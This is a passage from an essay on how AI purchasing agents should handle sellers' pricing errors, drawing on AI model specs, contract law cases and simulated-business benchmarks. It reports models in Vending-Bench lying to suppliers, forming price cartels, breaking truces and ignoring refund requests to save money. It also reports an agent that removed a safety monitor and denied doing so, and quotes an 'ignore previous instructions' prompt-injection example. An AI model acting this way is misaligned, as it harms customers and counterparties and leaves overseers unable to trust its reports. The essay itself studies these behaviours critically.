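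Where possible, the model should start on the uncontroversial part of the task while it asks its question. If the printers are needed urgently, the agent could order ten immediately and ask about the other 90.

The 2025 version also has the user and the model agree in advance on what the model may do, how much it may spend and when it must pause. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London, and the model proposes a total budget of $4,000 before booking anything. A total budget would help with the mistaken instruction in the printer example. A firm that expects to buy ten printers at up to $4,000 each might authorise $40,000, and an order for 100 printers at $3,990 each would cost almost ten times that. The budget would not prevent an order from the $39.90 listing, because the seller's error makes the order cheaper.

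Under another rule, models should limit side effects, especially irreversible ones, and prefer actions they can easily undo. In 2025 this was a "root" rule, which neither businesses nor users could override. The October revision made it a "user" rule, which either can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regretted the change, but it may make little practical difference because users could already authorise a great deal. A firm that tells its agent to complete final sales without confirmation can't rely on this rule for protection against its own typing errors.

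Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. Askell and colleagues accept that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they worry that rigid rules produce bad results in situations nobody anticipated. They also say an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, so they would not want an agent to stop whenever a price or quantity looked slightly odd.

Both approaches are sensible for mistaken instructions, where the agent and the firm have the same goal. They are harder to apply when the seller makes the mistake and the firm would gain from it.

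### What the seller is owed

Askell and colleagues distinguish Claude's principals from third parties, whose interests Claude should take into account without acting on their behalf. A seller that the firm's agent finds online is normally a third party. Claude should also be honest, and should generally put ethics before helpfulness to the user when the two conflict.

Claude therefore doesn't have to negotiate for the seller. If a printer is genuinely on sale at half price, Claude can buy it without suggesting that the seller charge more. Claude also may not invent a rival quote to push the price down. The $39.90 listing falls between these cases. An agent that orders without comment says nothing false, but it knowingly tries to take about $39,500 from someone who never meant to give it away. The constitution seems to weigh against ordering without at least raising the problem, though it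 leaves the decision to Claude's judgment.

The agent has a simpler reason to tell the firm about the error first, which applies even if the agent cares only about the firm. In England or Singapore, the contract is void if the buyer knows of the mistake. The firm may then have no printers when its new office opens, and it might have to defend a lawsuit if it has already taken delivery. A competent purchasing agent would want the firm to know this before relying on the order.

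OpenAI's 2025 rule on honesty is more explicit about third parties. By default, the model should not mislead the user, the developer or a third party, either by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information. But OpenAI describes such withholding as keeping back something that would materially change "the user's understanding of the truth". An agent that lies to the seller clearly breaks the rule, but one that silently orders at $39.90 arguably doesn't, because the seller isn't the user.

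Users and developers could also override this rule with an explicit instruction. For example, a firm could tell its agent never to mention pricing errors to sellers. Users can't override a separate rule that requires the model to obey applicable laws, but that rule would do little to protect the seller. Ordering something at a mistaken price is not normally illegal, even if the contract fails. The legal rule would help more if a customer paid the firm twice and the firm told its agent to hide the second payment, since dishonestly keeping a mistaken payment can be theft in England.

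OpenAI also told its models not to act as enforcers of laws or morality. So an agent should not secretly cancel the firm's order because it thinks the order is unfair to the seller. But it can point out the error and ask the firm what to do, as it would with any other fact that matters to the purchase.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives a reason for this restraint. If OpenAI trained its models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very large scale. That concern is serious when people disagree about politics or how to live, but much less so for pricing errors, because courts in England, Singapore and the United States already agree that a buyer who knows a price is misstated can't hold the seller to it.

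The October revision may give sellers somewhat more protection. Under the revision, as Newsroom America describes it, care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. A purchasing manager who hopes to deal with a supplier again would probably mention an obvious misplaced decimal point. But norms vary between buyers, and those who rushed to order the S$66 printers included a lawyer and a tax accountant.

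One example in the 2025 version closely resembles the Chevrolet chatbot incident. A visitor tells a car dealer's AI to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for $1, and the correct response is to decline. This protects a seller when someone tries to trick its agent, but not when the seller has made a mistake and is dealing with the buyer's agent.

A seller might try to protect itself by asking AI agents, in a notice on its website, to query any price that looks wrong. OpenAI's models should treat text on a web page as information rather than as an instruction, so the notice wouldn't bind a buying firm's agent. It could still matter in court, because if the agent has read where to report a suspected error and orders anyway, the firm looks more like a buyer who deliberately didn't ask.

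### Do the models behave as intended?

Askell and colleagues say that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the revised Spec, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A court that wants to know what an agent noticed about a price should therefore compare the agent's own account with a record of what it did.

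*SpecEval* (2025) tested more systematically whether AI models follow published guidelines. It used 2,360 prompts based on the guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had AI models grade how well responses from 16 models followed the relevant guideline. It found "significant and consistent discrepancies" between the guidelines and the models' behaviour.

The study appeared in September 2025, before either company adopted its current text. It tested compliance with the guidelines in general, and an AI grader can misjudge a response in either direction. The best evidence on how agents behave when another person's money is at stake comes from a simulated vending machine business.

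### Refunds in a simulated business

Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which an AI model manages a vending machine business for a simulated year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. The model buys stock from suppliers, sets prices and answers emails. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines and can write to each other.

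Futurism reports that the simulated suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 may try to exploit the agent, deliver late or go out of business. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did badly partly because it trusted them too much, and once paid a supplier before receiving an order specification. Because an agent that is too trusting can lose its principal's money, a developer that wants a more profitable agent has a reason to make it more suspicious and tougher in negotiations.

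Claude Opus 4.6 was more profitable than the previous record holder, Google's Gemini 3, finishing with an average of $8,017.59 compared with $5,478.16, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). But the model listed avoiding refunds among its winning strategies. It also lied to suppliers and organised a price cartel.

Anthropic's next models didn't steadily improve or get worse. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Opus 4.8 as a step forward in alignment but a step back in performance. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and the testers found none of the deceptive behaviour they had seen in Opus 4.6.

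The deception returned in June, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor was "quoting lower". It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. When it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. In separate business simulations, it formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

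Andon Labs then tested Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that across six runs, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and carried no clear penalty, which are reasons unrelated to whether the customer deserved the money.

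Opus 5 also made up competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing up products or setting minimum prices. It broke 11 truces with its competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

GPT-5.6 Sol was not always honest either. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that it proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. A model can therefore treat customers fairly well and competitors badly in the same simulation, so a single measure of how ethical it is may not reliably predict how it will treat a seller's pricing error.

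### Was it worth it?

Opus 5 saved very little by avoiding refunds. It paid about $1.42 in refunds per run, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid about $109. The difference, roughly $108, is about 1% of Opus 5's average final balance, which Vending Times reports as $11,182.

The reports differ on which model did best. TechRepublic says that GPT-5.6 Sol won despite its refunds, while Vending Times says that Opus 5 had the highest average balance. Both could be right if GPT-5.6 Sol won more of the individual runs. Either way, paying refunds didn't keep GPT-5.6 Sol from being competitive.

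The refund totals don't show how many customers had a good claim. A model that sold more faulty products would receive more complaints, and a generous model might pay claims that it should reject. But the totals differ by a factor of about 77, which would be hard to explain by complaints alone, and Opus 5's reasoning also suggests that complaints aren't the whole explanation.

The more honest of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 earned less, but the two models differ in many other ways, and two models are far too few to show whether honesty was why it earned less. If honesty does reduce what an agent earns in such simulations, developers who compete on the results will have a reason to tolerate some deception.

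### What refunds can tell us about slips

A customer who asks for a refund has already noticed the problem, while someone who accidentally pays twice may not have. An agent that ignores refund requests seems unlikely to return a second payment unprompted, so the results for Opus 5 are a bad sign. It is much harder to draw the opposite conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, which paid when customers asked but might not have said anything if they hadn't.

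Inventing a quote is also worse than keeping quiet about a seller's mistake. An agent that lies to suppliers for a better price would probably order the $39.90 printer, but an agent that never lies might order it too, since it could do so without saying anything false. So we can't tell from Opus 4.8's good results on deception whether it would take advantage of a seller's mistake.

The agent's instructions also matter. Vending-Bench tells the model to make as much money as possible over a year, while the firm in the printer example only wants ten printers for up to $4,000 each. An agent told to buy on those terms has little reason to prefer spending $399 in total to spending $39,900. A firm that tells its agent to minimise costs, or pays the agent's supplier a share of the savings, gives the agent a goal much closer to the one in Vending-Bench.

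A model may also behave differently because it suspects that nobody is really losing money. In its revised Spec, OpenAI tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when they see signs of a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. Mowshowitz thought it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, because a purchase's direct effects matter just as much. If models followed the rule reliably, developers could trust simulated results more. Until they do, some of the bad behaviour in Vending-Bench may be like bluffing in a board game. It would be unwise to dismiss all of it that way, because a purchasing agent uses much the same emails and order forms in real life and might mistake a real seller for part of a test.

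### A test that would settle it

No published experiment seems to have tested how an agent responds to a planted pricing error, accidental overpayment or mistyped instruction. The evidence is therefore indirect, though a direct test would not be difficult to run.

Researchers could build two versions of an online shop that both sell the printer at $39.90. In one, a note would say that the model is discontinued and the price is correct. In the other, a note of the same length would say that customers who buy ten or more pay $3,591 each. That makes sense only as a 10% discount from $3,990, so the single-unit price must be wrong. Everything else would be identical, including the prices at other shops. The researchers would tell the agent to buy 10 printers at up to $4,000 each.

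Researchers need the version with the genuine sale. If they tested only the mistaken listing and the agent refused to buy, they couldn't tell whether it was being considerate or had judged the shop to be a scam. The table shows how to interpret the main results.

| At the genuine sale price | At the mistaken price | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Usually orders ten | Usually asks or doesn't order | It recognises the slip and holds back |
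| Usually orders ten | Usually orders ten | It misses the slip, or notices and orders anyway |
| Rarely orders | Rarely orders | It distrusts any very low price |
| Usually orders ten | Often orders more than ten, or hurries | It recognises the slip and exploits it |

An agent that orders ten in both shops is the hardest to interpret. Researchers could read its log to see whether it mentioned an error, but the log may be incomplete. They could also show the mistaken page to a separate copy of the model and ask what price the seller intended. If the copy nearly always answers $3,990, the model can spot the error. The agent might still have missed the error while shopping, since a direct question is a strong hint.

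The difference between noticing the error and missing it matters most under a rule like Singapore's, which lets a careless buyer keep the bargain.

The number of runs needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose the agent orders in 90% of runs at the genuine sale price. The researchers would need about 30 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60% at the mistaken price, using the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm. They would need about 200 of each to detect a fall to only 80%. Either number is feasible for a simulated purchase that takes a few minutes.

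The test should also vary the instruction. An agent might ask about the price when told to buy ten printers, but order immediately when told to get the best possible deal or maximise the firm's profit. If so, firms and developers could reduce the problem by changing the instructions. Another version could explicitly tell the agent to take advantage of pricing errors, to see whether the model's ethical training still affects what it does.

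Researchers could use invoices to test whether an agent's honesty depends on who benefits. Suppose the agent's firm buys ten printers for $39,900, and the seller's invoice is for $399,000 in half of the runs and $3,990 in the other half. Any competent agent should query the first invoice. If it does so but pays the second without comment, poor arithmetic can't explain its silence. Researchers could run the same kind of test with a customer who pays the firm twice, comparing how often the agent returns the money when the customer complains with how often it does so when nobody has noticed.

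To test how an agent handles mistaken instructions, researchers would use a matched pair of orders, one for 100 printers from a firm with ten staff and the same order from a firm with 100 staff. They would record whether the agent carries out the order, changes it, asks about it or waits. They would also have to count unnecessary questions, because an agent that queries every order would catch every mistake but be useless.

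Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem, because most instructions are correct. For example, a firm's agent might place 200 orders a day, one of which contains an error. If the agent questions 5% of the correct orders, employees will answer about ten needless questions a day for that one error. If it questions 0.5% of them, employees will answer about one.

Developers could eventually train their models to pass such a test without making them more careful elsewhere. Changing the products, prices and clues between tests would make that harder. Researchers could also run a few trials through a real shop they own, selling real printers to agents whose developers don't know about the experiment. The agents would have no simulation to detect, and the researchers could cancel any order placed at the wrong price.

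## Should AI agents be barred from profiting from errors they recognise?

Developers can decide how agents should react to slips before anyone tests how they do react. One option is to bar an agent that recognises a slip in a counterparty's terms from trying to hold the counterparty to them. A developer could train this rule into a model, a marketplace could require it of every agent that trades there, or a legislature could make it law. The rule would not cover unwise choices, so an agent could still buy a printer that a shop had deliberately priced below cost.

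### The case for a bar

In every legal system compared earlier, a buyer who knows that a price is a mistake risks losing the contract, so a bar would mostly take away gains that the firm has no legal right to. If the firm keeps ten printers bought for $399, that will usually be because the seller never noticed the mistake or decided that suing would cost too much.

Exploiting a known mistake also resembles deceit. An agent that orders at $39.90 acts as if it believed the price was correct, and it succeeds only if the seller doesn't notice the mistake. A silent buyer, unlike a liar, hasn't caused the mistake, but that difference shrinks if the agent tries to keep the seller from noticing, such as by splitting a large order into small ones so that nobody at the shop reviews it.

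Agents could also exploit pricing errors on a larger scale, because human shoppers mostly come across them by accident, while thousands of copies of an agent could look for them all day. Even without AI, the S$66 printers attracted 784 buyers in about five days. A seller that can absorb the loss from an occasional lucky customer might not survive if every error attracted orders within minutes. Developers can't assume that agents will hold back on their own, since some of the models in Vending-Bench lied to suppliers and avoided refunds to make more money.

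### When does it pay to try?

Suppose the firm doesn't care whether it is being fair and wants to know only whether ordering at $39.90 is worthwhile. If it keeps the printers, it saves $39,501. If the seller finds out and the firm has to give them back, the attempt costs it $3,000 in legal advice, staff time and delay. If *p* is the chance of keeping the printers, trying pays on average when

*p* × $39,501 > (1 − *p*) × $3,000

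This means *p* must be greater than $3,000 ÷ ($39,501 + $3,000), or about 7%. So the firm would profit on average even if it expected to fail nine times out of ten.

The threshold depends heavily on what a failed attempt costs.

| Cost of a failed attempt | Chance of keeping the goods above which trying pays |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 20% |
| $3,000 | 7% |
| $300 | 0.8% |
| $30 | 0.08% |
| Nothing | Any chance at all |

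If the seller cancels before delivery and refunds the $399, the firm has lost almost nothing by trying. AAA-ICDR expects disputes to be costly. High costs would give firms some reason to be careful, but they also discourage sellers from suing. A seller that would have to spend $50,000 to recover $39,501 may accept the loss, which makes the firm more likely to keep the printers.

Cheaper disputes would help sellers recover their losses, but they would also lower the threshold towards zero. A firm could then let its agent order from every suspicious listing it found and leave the sellers to sort out the orders.

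Automation also makes the errors cheaper to find. Suppose one listing in 10,000 contains an error as valuable as this one. With a 10% chance of success and a $3,000 cost of failure, each error is worth about $1,250 to the firm on average. If an employee spends 50 cents' worth of time on each listing, finding one error would cost $5,000, so the search would lose money. An agent that checks each listing for one cent would find one for $100, so the search would be profitable.

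Refusing to enforce the contract is a weak deterrent because it only puts the firm back where it started. A railway would have the same problem if it charged people it caught without a ticket only the normal fare. If the firm had an even chance of keeping the printers, a failed attempt would have to cost it more than $39,501 to make trying unprofitable. Courts don't normally penalise a failed contract claim that heavily, so it may be more effective to stop the agent from placing the order.

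### News from the British fleet

Opponents of a bar can point to a long tradition of letting traders profit from what they know. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817).

On the night of 18 February 1815, three men came back to New Orleans from the British fleet with news that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty. The brother of one of them told Hector Organ the next morning. Soon after sunrise, Organ called on Francis Girault, a partner in the merchant firm Laidlaw & Co., to finish negotiating the purchase of 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of tobacco. Girault asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. There was no evidence that Organ said anything false, but he did not mention the treaty.

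They agreed on a price of about $7,545. The news then raised the value of the tobacco by 30% to 50%, because peace would end the British blockade of the port, as Kull explains in *Unilateral Mistake*. Laidlaw took the tobacco back, and Organ sued.

Chief Justice Marshall held that Organ did not have to share the news. He thought it would be difficult to set proper limits on a duty to share information that both sides could get. But he added that neither side may say or do anything "tending to impose upon the other". The court ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether Organ had done so. The case is therefore weaker support for an agent that dodges a seller's direct question, such as whether the order looks right.

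Critics soon attacked the decision. In an essay on contracts, Gulian Verplanck argued that it conflicted with the civil law, which derives from Roman law and expects the two sides to deal on equal terms. Chief Justice Gibson of Pennsylvania replied that this principle might have suited an age of few and simple transactions but would bring modern commerce to a halt. Speed is a weaker argument now that an AI agent can send a question in a second, though a person may still have to answer it. By 1978, the American scholar George Palmer thought many courts would probably decide against Organ.

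Pothier, a French jurist whom Laidlaw's lawyer cited, discussed a merchant who brings corn to Rhodes during a shortage and knows that many more ships are about to arrive. Pothier accepted that no court would help buyers who later complained about the merchant's silence, but he found that silence hard to excuse morally. A developer can hold its agents to this higher moral standard, even where a court would not.

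In any case, Girault in *Laidlaw* meant to sell at the price he agreed to, and was mistaken only about what the tobacco would soon be worth. Kull contrasts the case with *Webster v Cecil*, where the seller made a slip and wrote down the wrong price.

### Which knowledge deserves a reward?

In *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978), the law professor Anthony Kronman tried to explain why courts let some people keep quiet about what they know but not others. He argued that the law should protect information gained through a deliberate and costly search, but not information acquired by chance. People would have little reason to pay for such a search if they then had to give away the results. Kronman therefore described the right to stay silent as a kind of property right.

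According to Kull, for example, the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur spent about $3 million on aerial surveys, then paid $18,000 plus a tenth of any profits for mining rights that turned out to be worth an estimated $1 billion. The company would have had much less reason to do the surveys if it had been required to tell the landowners what it found.

Organ's case fits the theory less well. He owed his advantage mainly to a contact who was due a third of the profit from the purchase, although his lawyer praised him for getting up early. The news was also about to become public. Learning it slightly sooner let Organ make money at the seller's expense, but it didn't end the blockade or produce more tobacco.

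Kronman also asks who could have prevented a mistake most easily, which is usually the person who made it. In one case he discusses, a subcontractor misunderstood the specifications for some lenses and had to compensate the main contractor, which bought them elsewhere at a higher price. The subcontractor could have read the plans more carefully. But Kronman recognises a well-established exception when the other side knows, or should know, about the error, as with an obvious clerical mistake in a bid. The exception makes economic sense because someone who has noticed a mistake can prevent the loss just by mentioning it.

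### Is spotting a typo worth rewarding?

An agent that scans a million listings for misplaced decimal points is carrying out a deliberate and costly search. Taken literally, the distinction between search and chance would therefore seem to give it more protection than a shopper who happens to see the $39.90 printer. Kronman's exception for known clerical errors is needed to avoid this odd result.

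Later writers added a distinction between productive information, which helps people make better use of things, and redistributive information, which only moves money from one person to another. *Mistake in Contract* combines the two distinctions and concludes that the law should protect deliberately acquired information if it is productive, but require people to disclose it if it is redistributive.

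Knowing about a typo lets a buyer take money from the seller but creates almost no value. The seller already knows what it meant to charge, and the same ten printers could go to the same office at $3,990 each. The firm gains $39,501, and the seller loses the same amount. Money that buyers spend hunting for typos, and that sellers spend catching them first, is therefore mostly wasted.

It would be different if the firm's agent studied the repair manuals and worked out that a cheap, discontinued printer could do the same job as a new one. The agent should be free to buy the printer without explaining why, because its research puts a neglected machine to better use.

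Finding a typo can still be useful if the agent reports it, because the seller can then correct the price before anyone else orders. Sellers can pay for these reports, as software companies pay people who report security flaws. A $50 reward would cost the printer seller much less than losing $39,501.

Kull doubts that courts should sort information this way. Judges would need economic experts to decide which information was productive, and people would lose some of their freedom to keep what they know to themselves. Kull also thinks Kronman's theory doesn't explain the cases, because it treats two different problems as one. Borden (2008), like Kronman, describes the rules on silence and on one-sided mistakes as conceptually similar. Kull's own explanation, which is older and simpler, is that people can't form a contract on terms they know the other side has not agreed to.

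Kull's main example is a 12-year-old collector who bought a baseball card marked "1200/" for $12, after an inexperienced clerk misread the price tag. The shop's owner said he had meant to charge $1,200. If the boy knew that, Kull argues, there was no contract. But if the owner had priced the card at $12 because he didn't know what it was worth, the boy could have kept it, even if he knew its value. The two sides settled just before the judge was due to rule, agreeing to auction the card for charity.

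Under both the economic argument and Kull's, the buyer of the $39.90 printer has no good claim to the gain. The two arguments differ on cases like Statoil's, where Dreyfus's knowledge was redistributive but the mistake was about a date, not a term. A bar limited to slips would leave traders free to stay silent in such cases. It would also be easier to build, because the agent would only have to judge what the seller meant to charge, not whether its own knowledge was useful to society.

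### Would a law-following agent refuse?

Some legal scholars want AI agents to follow the law even when their principals tell them not to. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent should be loyal to its principal only within the law, just as a human agent has to obey only lawful instructions. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so serves the principal and the risk seems worth taking. They compare these henchmen to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because of what might happen to him if he breaks it. A firm that orders the printers because it has more than a 7% chance of keeping them is reasoning the same way.

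O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs), and don't insist that they obey every law. They think the case is clearest for agents doing government work. They propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls this idea their central innovation. A follow-up report by O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, still cautiously calls such agents a "plausibly desirable" form of the technology.

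None of this clearly stops an agent from ordering the $39.90 printers, because courts only refuse to enforce the contract. They likewise refuse to enforce a will with too few witnesses, but writing such a will does not break the law.

If the contract is void, however, the seller normally still owns the printers, and a firm that refuses to return them is probably committing a tort. Lying to keep the seller from noticing the mistake could be fraud. An agent that follows the law should refuse to help with either, so it could place the order but couldn't help the firm keep the printers once the seller asked for them back. There is little point in building an agent that starts a transaction it may later have to refuse to defend.

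O'Keefe and colleagues also discuss how an agent should act when the law is unclear. One possibility is to predict what a court would decide. They say the agent should ignore the chance of bribing a judge or hiding evidence, because neither makes the conduct legal. By the same reasoning, it should ignore the chance that the seller never notices the mistake. If the agent expects a court to find no contract, it should assume that the firm has no right to the $39,501, however likely the firm is to get away with it.

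That would go further than the law, which leaves it to the seller to object. The extension seems reasonable, because the main reason to place the order is the hope that the seller won't object.

They also suggest that courts could police AI agents by refusing to give legal effect to their actions. For example, a person might be able to escape a disadvantageous contract that an AI henchman had persuaded them to sign. The law of mistake already works in a similar way, but the printer calculation shows why this remedy may not be enough by itself.

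### Loyalty and competition

A firm might object that it is paying for an agent to serve the firm's interests, not the seller's. But the firm can find out about the bar before it chooses the agent, just as an employer can learn that a human buyer won't exploit suppliers' typing errors. This is a better reply than saying that agents only have to obey lawful instructions, which is incomplete because placing the order is lawful.

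The agent would be disloyal if it skipped the listing and paid $3,990 elsewhere without telling the firm, because the firm would never know that it could have asked whether the low price was real. So any rule against profiting from recognised errors should require the agent to tell the firm when it passes up an offer for this reason.

The firm may also worry about rivals whose agents exploit known errors. Rivals that get printers for $39.90 and keep them can undercut firms that pay the full price. This is a reason for marketplaces or legislatures to adopt a bar that covers everyone, since a developer that restricts only its own agents might lose customers without protecting many sellers.

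### Would sellers become careless?

If agents never took advantage of errors, sellers would have less reason to check their prices. They would still have some reason, because they would lose money on errors that nobody recognised. If a seller typed $3,690 instead of $3,990 and nobody noticed, it would lose $3,000 on an order of ten. Sellers would also have to spend time answering questions and correcting orders.

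A seller has reason to install a simple price check even without the risk of a $39,501 loss. Once the agent has seen the error, asking about that one listing takes much less work than having the seller recheck every listing.

### False alarms and dishonest sellers

Agents will sometimes mistake a real sale for an error. In the earlier calculation, half-price listings were 1,000 times more likely to be real sales than errors, so an agent that refused them all would give up 1,000 bargains for each mistake it avoided exploiting. At $399, where the odds were even, refusing would cost the firm an average of $17,955 in lost savings. This is a good argument against requiring agents to refuse every suspicious price, but a much weaker one against requiring them to ask the seller first, because a shop running a real sale will usually be happy to confirm it.

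But a shop that regrets a clearance price could answer the agent's question by lying and calling the price a typo. Often this makes no difference, because the shop can usually refuse an order before its software accepts it. If the shop has already accepted, it should have to produce evidence of the mistake, as the Lexus dealer did in *Donovan*.

A marketplace could also require any seller that claims a mistake to correct the price immediately for everyone. The seller couldn't then turn away an order for ten printers while still using the $39.90 price to attract other customers. The agent can help by asking a neutral question, such as "Is $39.90 the correct price for one printer?", without mentioning what other shops charge.

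### Three possible rules

The simplest rule bars the agent from completing the deal. It should apply only when the agent is nearly certain that a term is a mistake, because refusing a real bargain costs the firm money. The $39.90 printer meets that standard. If there is a 1% chance that the price is genuine, the firm would give up about $395 in expected savings by refusing. Researchers could easily test the rule by checking whether the agent placed the order. But the rule alone leaves the wrong price on the website for the next buyer.

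If the agent orders anyway, the firm is responsible to the seller, who can resist the contract under the ordinary law of mistake. The firm might then have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, if that company promised that the agent would follow the rule.

Alternatively, a rule could require the agent to ask the counterparty first. Asking takes little effort, so the rule could apply whenever the agent has a real reason to suspect a mistake, even if it thinks the price is probably right. It would therefore cover the $399 printer too. If the seller doesn't reply, the agent should not order.

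If a firm's agent didn't ask, a court could enforce this rule by treating the firm as if it knew what the seller would have said, as the Second Circuit did with Revlon's lenders. If the seller confirms the price, the seller should normally be bound by it. But the seller's own AI agent may confirm the price without checking, so a buyer's agent that still thinks the price is wrong should then ask for a person.

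A third possibility is to require the agent to tell its principal about the error and let the principal decide. The agent would have to report anything the principal would want to know, including the risk that the contract won't hold. If the agent says nothing, its supplier may have to answer to the principal. If it reports the error and an employee orders anyway, the principal must answer to the seller. AAA-ICDR warns that it may later be hard to establish on whose authority an agent agreed to something, and a recorded approval would help.

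This rule respects the principal's wishes most, but it protects the seller least, because the employee can make the same 7% calculation or tell the agent in advance to buy whenever it finds an error. It works better combined with one of the other rules than on its own. For example, the agent could tell the firm about the $39.90 price and ask the seller about it at the same time.

| | Do not complete the deal | Ask the counterparty first | Tell the principal |
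|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Near certainty of a slip | A real reason to suspect a slip | Anything the principal would want to know about a possible slip |
| Who answers if the agent breaks the rule | The firm to the seller, and perhaps the supplier to the firm | The firm to the seller, and perhaps the supplier to the firm | The supplier, perhaps, to the firm |
| What happens with the $39.90 printer | The agent buys elsewhere | The seller corrects or confirms the price | An employee decides whether to order |
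| On an exchange with final trades | Possible as a preset price limit | Usually impractical | Possible only as a policy set in advance |

### When trades are final

These rules are harder to apply on an exchange whose users have agreed that trades are final. If a trader can nearly always keep what it gains, the threat of losing the contract hardly deters it. But unlike the printer seller, the other users knew they might trade at a bad price, and they may benefit from finality themselves when someone else makes a mistake.

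Asking the seller first rarely works in automated trading, because the programs may trade within a fraction of a second and the buyer may not know who the seller is. An employee can't approve each trade that quickly either, but the firm can decide beforehand what its agent should do about extreme prices. Under the majority's test in *Quoine v B2C2*, a decision to profit from other people's errors could count against the firm.

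The firm could enforce a ban on completing such deals with a price limit that stops its agent from trading at more than, say, ten times the rate on other exchanges. Too tight a limit could do harm, because prices sometimes move sharply for genuine reasons, and traders who buy after a fall help to bring the price back up. If every agent stopped trading whenever a price looked odd, a brief disruption could last longer.

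The exchange is better placed to deal with the problem because it can see every order and reject one at 250 times the market rate before anybody trades on it. It can also use its user agreement to reserve the power to cancel such trades, which Quoine failed to do.
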